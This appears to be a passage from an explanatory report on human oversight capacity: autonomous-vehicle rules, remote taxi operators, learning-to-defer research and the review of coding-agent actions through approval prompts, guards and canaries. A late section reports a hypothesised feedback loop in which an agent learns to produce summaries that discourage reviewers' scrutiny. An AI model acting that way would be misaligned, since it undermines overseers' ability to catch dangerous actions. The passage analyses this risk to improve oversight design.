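Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules on 24 June 2026 for cars that can drive without a human driver. The rules have two parallel texts, for countries with different certification systems. The version for countries that approve vehicles under the UN's 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it becomes binding after six months unless more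 than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

The new rules keep the careful and competent driver as a general standard but depend much less on fixed values. The draft global text sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The draft states, for instance, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the user must get immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate the system succeeded.

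A manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and then monitor its vehicles in use. The rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

This lets manufacturers use better operator models. A safety case could include a full distribution of takeover times, with separate results for older drivers or people who were reading. Monitoring could then show whether customers behave as the study participants did, and whether they become slower after a year of uneventful trips. But a manufacturer could also present an average from a convenient group of participants, and the authority would need enough expertise to notice.

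The rules leave much to interpretation. For example, one provision refers to whether the user's gaze is on the area relevant to the driving task. A proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would divide this area into zones such as the mirrors, the windscreen and the instruments. Depending on the system and the situation, the user might need to have looked at only one zone or at several. A camera can easily check which zones a user looks at, but people can look at a mirror without taking in what it shows, just as Bainbridge's plant operators could write down readings without noticing them. The guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

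### Remote operators for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. When it cannot decide what to do, it can stop and ask a remote operator, who may confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle. One operator serves many vehicles, so the number of vehicles per operator is an obvious figure to ask for. Fan-out, the early formula for this number, was limited by its use of averages, and a ratio has the same limitation.

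Suppose each taxi asks for help once every two hours and each request takes 90 seconds. Forty taxis produce 20 requests per hour, which keep one operator busy for half the time. That sounds comfortable. But if requests arrive at random, the operator is already busy with another taxi when about half of them come in. If ten operators share 400 taxis, the ratio is the same, yet only about 4% of requests have to wait, because all ten are rarely busy at once. (This calculation uses a standard queueing model in which the time per request also varies at random.)

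The taxis can share operators only while they run into trouble independently. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 200 of the 400 taxis need help at once, the ten operators need half an hour to respond to them all. A ratio of taxis to operators calculated from an ordinary day does not account for such a surge.

The evidence for a ratio would therefore have to include the distribution of waiting times, in both typical and the worst hours, and the number of wrong answers operators give when rushed. It should also cover what the taxi does while it waits, because a taxi stopped on a level crossing cannot wait several minutes the way one parked at the kerb can.

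The number of vehicles one operator can handle also depends on the operator's task. An operator who only gives advice can take a few seconds to think, but one who steers the car remotely is part of a control loop that runs through a mobile network. The crossover model shows how quickly added delay makes such a loop oscillate. A remote driver must give one vehicle full attention, so a ratio of vehicles per operator set for advice does not apply to remote driving.

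### What fixed numbers leave out

Fixed numbers have practical advantages for a regulator. A test centre can check with a stopwatch that a car waits at least ten seconds, and every centre will get the same answer. The manufacturer cannot improve the result by choosing participants who react quickly.

Checking a rule based on a distribution takes much more testing. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of drivers take over in time, a manufacturer could test 59 randomly chosen drivers and find that none is late. For 99% of drivers, it would need to test 299. Separate results for older drivers, or for people absorbed in a film, would require the same number of participants from each group. If a single driver were late, the manufacturer would have to test more people or redesign the car.

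A fixed takeover time mostly disadvantages the slowest operators. Suppose that nine drivers in ten are late for 1% of requests, while the tenth is late for 36%. The overall rate is 4.5%, the same as in the middle row of the table of takeover times. With 20 requests a year, a typical driver's car stops in traffic about once every five years, and the slow driver's car about seven times a year. A regulator who looks only at the overall rate cannot distinguish this population from one in which every driver is late for 4.5% of requests.

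Regulation 157 sets ten seconds as a minimum, so a car could learn how long its driver usually takes to respond and request a takeover earlier for drivers who need longer. Before a motorway exit, ten more seconds of warning at 130 km/h only require the car to make the request 361 m sooner. At the same speed, there isn't time for the extra warning if the sensors detect roadworks from 400 m away, so the car has to slow down while it waits for a response, whoever is driving.

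## Modelling the people who supervise software agents

A remote operator for driverless taxis answers requests from many vehicles, and each request takes time away from the others. Programmers who use coding agents have a similar job. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans a task, edits files and runs commands on its own. A wrong command can delete files or expose a password, so the usual safeguard is for the agent to stop and ask for a person's approval before a risky action.

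Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval for every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each request therefore takes a few seconds to answer and can also make the reviewer less likely to notice a dangerous action later. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that agents change oversight from issuing commands to allocating attention.

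In the emergency handover example, practice raised the operator's probability *p* of averting an accident. Each approval request may instead lower *p*, so a designer has to decide which requests are worth making.

### Learning to defer

Research on this decision began with programs that classify things. In learning to defer, a program either classifies a case itself or hands it to a person. For example, it might diagnose a medical scan or pass it to a doctor. An older method, rejection learning, hands over every case in which the program's confidence is low, which can increase errors. If the program is 70% likely to be right about a scan and the doctor is right on only 60% of similar scans, the program should give its own diagnosis.

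The ideal rule gives each case to the program or person most likely to get it right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert were better than everyone else, this rule would send that expert every case, and no expert has time for that. The rule also treats all errors alike, although missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm.

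DeCCaF uses one model to estimate the probability that the program is right about a case, and another to estimate this probability for each expert. An optimiser then distributes the cases to minimise the expected loss from errors without giving anyone more than they can handle. The expert model needs only one expert's decision per past case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every expert's decision on every case, which few workplaces record.

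A small example shows why the optimiser considers all cases together. Two fraud analysts each have time for one alert:

| | Chance of a correct decision on alert 1 | Chance of a correct decision on alert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 95% | 90% |
| Second analyst | 90% | 60% |

If the software assigns alert 1 first, to the best analyst for it, alert 2 goes to the second analyst, and the team makes 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct decisions on average. Giving each analyst the other's alert raises the average to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

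Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and did at least about as well as the other methods in every scenario. In DeCCaF, the capacity limit is a fixed number of cases, and an analyst is as accurate on the last case as on the first.

### An expert who tires

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop the assumption of constant accuracy. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases it has passed to the expert. If ρ is this number, the expert's accuracy *w* first rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

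w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (ρ/ρ_peak)² until the peak

w(ρ) = w_low + (w_peak − w_low) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid))) after it

Here ρ_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, ρ_mid is the number at which the decline is fastest, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings, an expert who handled all 100 cases in a session would start at 90% accuracy, reach 100% after five cases, drop to about 85% by the 38th and finish near 70%.

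Because each deferred case changes the expert's later accuracy, FALCON has to plan ahead. Suppose the expert is right with probability 0.95 when fresh and 0.70 after handling one case, while the program is right with probability 0.80 on the first case and 0.50 on the second. A rule that looks at one case at a time defers both, since the expert is more accurate each time, and gets 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65 cases right on average. Deferring only the second case gets 0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75 right on average.

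Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with a limit on some running total, in this case the number of cases the expert handles. The software learns a strategy by trial and error in simulation, with a penalty that grows when the expert's share of the work leaves the permitted range.

They tested FALCON on four collections of images. The scores below are the average accuracy over all ways of dividing the work, from the expert alone to the program alone:

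| Images | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Collagen fibres under a microscope (MiceBone) | 86.1% | 84.6% |

They also trained and tested every method on the everyday objects with three particular fatigue patterns. FALCON's lead was 0.8 percentage points when the expert hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. This suggests that the advantage comes from taking fatigue into account.

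All the experts were simulated, however. A simulated expert gives the right label with probability *w* and otherwise a random wrong one, no matter how hard the image is. Accuracy in the test followed FALCON's own formula, which gave it an advantage over the competing methods because they assume constant accuracy. As one check, Zhang and colleagues gave a simulated expert the decline measured in a published study of mammogram reading, where radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best. Using human data makes the shape of the decline more credible, but no radiologist worked with the software.

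Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every case tires the simulated expert equally and that the expert does not recover during a session. FALCON also maximises average accuracy without bounding the probability of a serious error.

### How many actions a reviewer should see

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies these ideas to coding agents. A program called a guard gives every proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run at once, and the guard escalates the rest to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

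Turan collected 125 actions, most of them hard to judge, such as installing a software package or deploying to a test server. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* the reviewer's capacity. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and only one in five from the 65th on.

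| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates everything, the reviewer sees 125 actions and is least reliable for about 60 of them. If it escalates 64%, the reviewer sees 80 actions and is least reliable for only about 15. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but the reviewer catches more of the rest.

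The formula gives the effect of a single request. Suppose a reviewer is past capacity, has a current reliability of 0.8 and will see 20 more requests, each dangerous with probability 0.3. One extra request lowers reliability by 0.02 for each of the 20, which adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.12 missed dangerous actions on average. The extra request is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that its action is dangerous is at least 0.12/0.8, or 15%.

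Turan says that he assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it, and that the result follows from it. If the reviewer's reliability never fell, each additional review could only help, and the best policy would be to escalate everything. Before adding fatigue, Turan set a penalty of 50 for running an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for running one that needed approval and 1 for a false alarm, and found that escalating nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty. Assuming that the reviewer tires changed the recommended design, but the figures of 64% and 42% are not estimates for real reviewers.

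The formula also does not account for time, so a reviewer who sees 125 actions in a month tires as much as one who sees them in an hour. The operator in Savla and Frazzoli's queueing model, by contrast, recovers between tasks. The formula's assumption that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake is unrealistic too, so Turan treats his percentages of missed actions as lower bounds.

The labels are also a weakness because they are one person's judgement. Turan asked a language model to label the same actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Whether an action is "too risky to run without asking" depends partly on how much risk a person accepts, whereas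 fraud alerts and medical images usually have a right answer that someone can eventually establish.

### What users do with approval requests

Usage data show that many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, the program that runs commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

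In Turan's simulation, reviewers become careless but never switch off the requests. If a quarter of them did, and the guard escalated everything to the others, the share of dangerous actions that got through with *C* = 25 would rise from 57% to about 68% (0.75 × 57% + 25%). A designer who adds requests therefore has to consider how many users will switch them off.

According to flowhat blog's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic also found that users approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure is weak evidence of inattention, though it is often taken as a sign of it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer might refuse those 10 and another 60 that are merely unwanted, and approve the other 930. A careless reviewer who refused 70 at random would also approve 930, including about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Anthropic would have to know which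 requests were dangerous to tell the two reviewers apart.

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes an alternative that Anthropic introduced in March 2026. The software makes the permission decisions itself, and safeguards check each action before it runs. Auto mode became available to all users in July and the default on several subscription plans in August. Anthropic says that research by its own staff and by third parties suggests auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts. Typical behaviour is the right comparison, since few users read every prompt. But the claim comes from the company that sells the product, and being safer than an inattentive person is a low standard for irreversible actions.

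Approval prompts are only part of how people supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result.

A developer who restricts the agent in advance, or corrects its plan before it starts, changes how many risky actions it later proposes. In Turan's simulation, the actions are fixed and the person can only approve or refuse them. A fuller operator model would include setting restrictions and correcting plans, which may be a better use of the person's attention than reviewing one more action after many others.

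The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 were experienced with agents. The interviews are good evidence of which practices exist, but they cannot show how common those practices are or how many errors the practices catch.

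### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

For that, researchers have to know where the mistakes are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the check did not detect, in the other two. One program with a silent defect added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could find this by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the total was not zero.

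Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far they got:

| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

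The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. A reminder to be careful would probably not have helped them much, because they did not know what to look for. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking people how sure they were would therefore give a system little information about whether they had found the defect.

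Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51.4% in the last three, which does not fit a curve in which the reviewer starts out perfect and declines. Between the two rounds they saw how their first solutions had done, and some said this made them more suspicious. Six tasks are too few to reveal much fatigue, but they show that reliability can rise with experience and feedback as well as fall with workload. Reliability also varied by person, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, and by task, with success ranging from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the easiest.

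The agent's recent performance may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this holds up, a model of the reviewer needs to include the agent's recent successes and failures, much as the table-clearing robot's model tracked trust. The second figure comes from only six people, though, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

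The 39% result makes it hard to justify assuming that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but it is not an estimate of how many dangerous commands people would stop. The study tested reviews of finished code, which take minutes, whereas people often spend only seconds on an approval prompt. Participants also had less at stake than they would in their own projects.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

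*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents is one cause of poor oversight. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging actions that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Extended use then weakens the skills needed to judge those actions, which the paper summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators.

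Mitchell and colleagues describe, but do not measure, a potential feedback loop that did not arise with automated plants. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary as readily as a sound plan. If training counts both approvals as successes, the agent may learn to produce summaries that discourage scrutiny.

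One objection is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but point out that a tired person may not read them and that they can also create unjustified trust. Their position paper draws on other people's studies. Some of its evidence about lost skills comes from self-reports and early experiments, so the case that attention is limited is stronger than the case that agents permanently damage judgement.

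Several of their proposals would reduce the number of requests. A developer can specify what the agent may do without asking, let software check whatever needs no human judgement, and have the agent present a finished piece of work for one review instead of asking at every step. Experienced users seem to want something similar. Of the 21 surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on coding agents, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened. These preferences may differ from what helps users catch errors.

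Grouping actions reduces the number of requests more than it reduces the attention they require. If an agent combined Turan's 125 actions into 25 batches of five, a reviewer with *C* = 25 would remain at full reliability only if reading five actions were no more tiring than reading one. Grouping does save attention when the actions are related and the reviewer can understand them together. Batches also have to exclude irreversible actions, because the agent has already carried out a batch by the time the reviewer sees it.

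Choosing requests well also requires software that can recognise risk. Turan's guard could not do this reliably, and could catch every dangerous action only by escalating practically every safe one as well. With such a guard, reducing the number of requests lets more of the dangerous actions run unseen. One way around this is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can do little damage. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

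Mitchell and colleagues also recommend measures that demand more attention, such as asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the agent's. These measures make sense for a few important decisions, but more users would probably switch the requests off if the agent applied them to every command.

A designer deciding how many requests to make needs a measured reliability curve rather than the one Turan assumed. An experiment to measure it would need to include both harmless and harmful actions and last long enough for people to tire. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used 18 actions, 11 that were required and 7 that went too far. This mixture lets researchers count both needless refusals and harmful approvals, but a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would not yet have tired by the end.

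Employers can also collect data with canaries, which are known errors planted in the agent's work to see whether the reviewer notices them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses canaries a break or different work. Canaries measure reliability on the job, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their reliability runs from about 36% to 81%. A separate estimate for each hour of the day would require hundreds of canaries, and each uses some of the attention that the employer is trying to measure.
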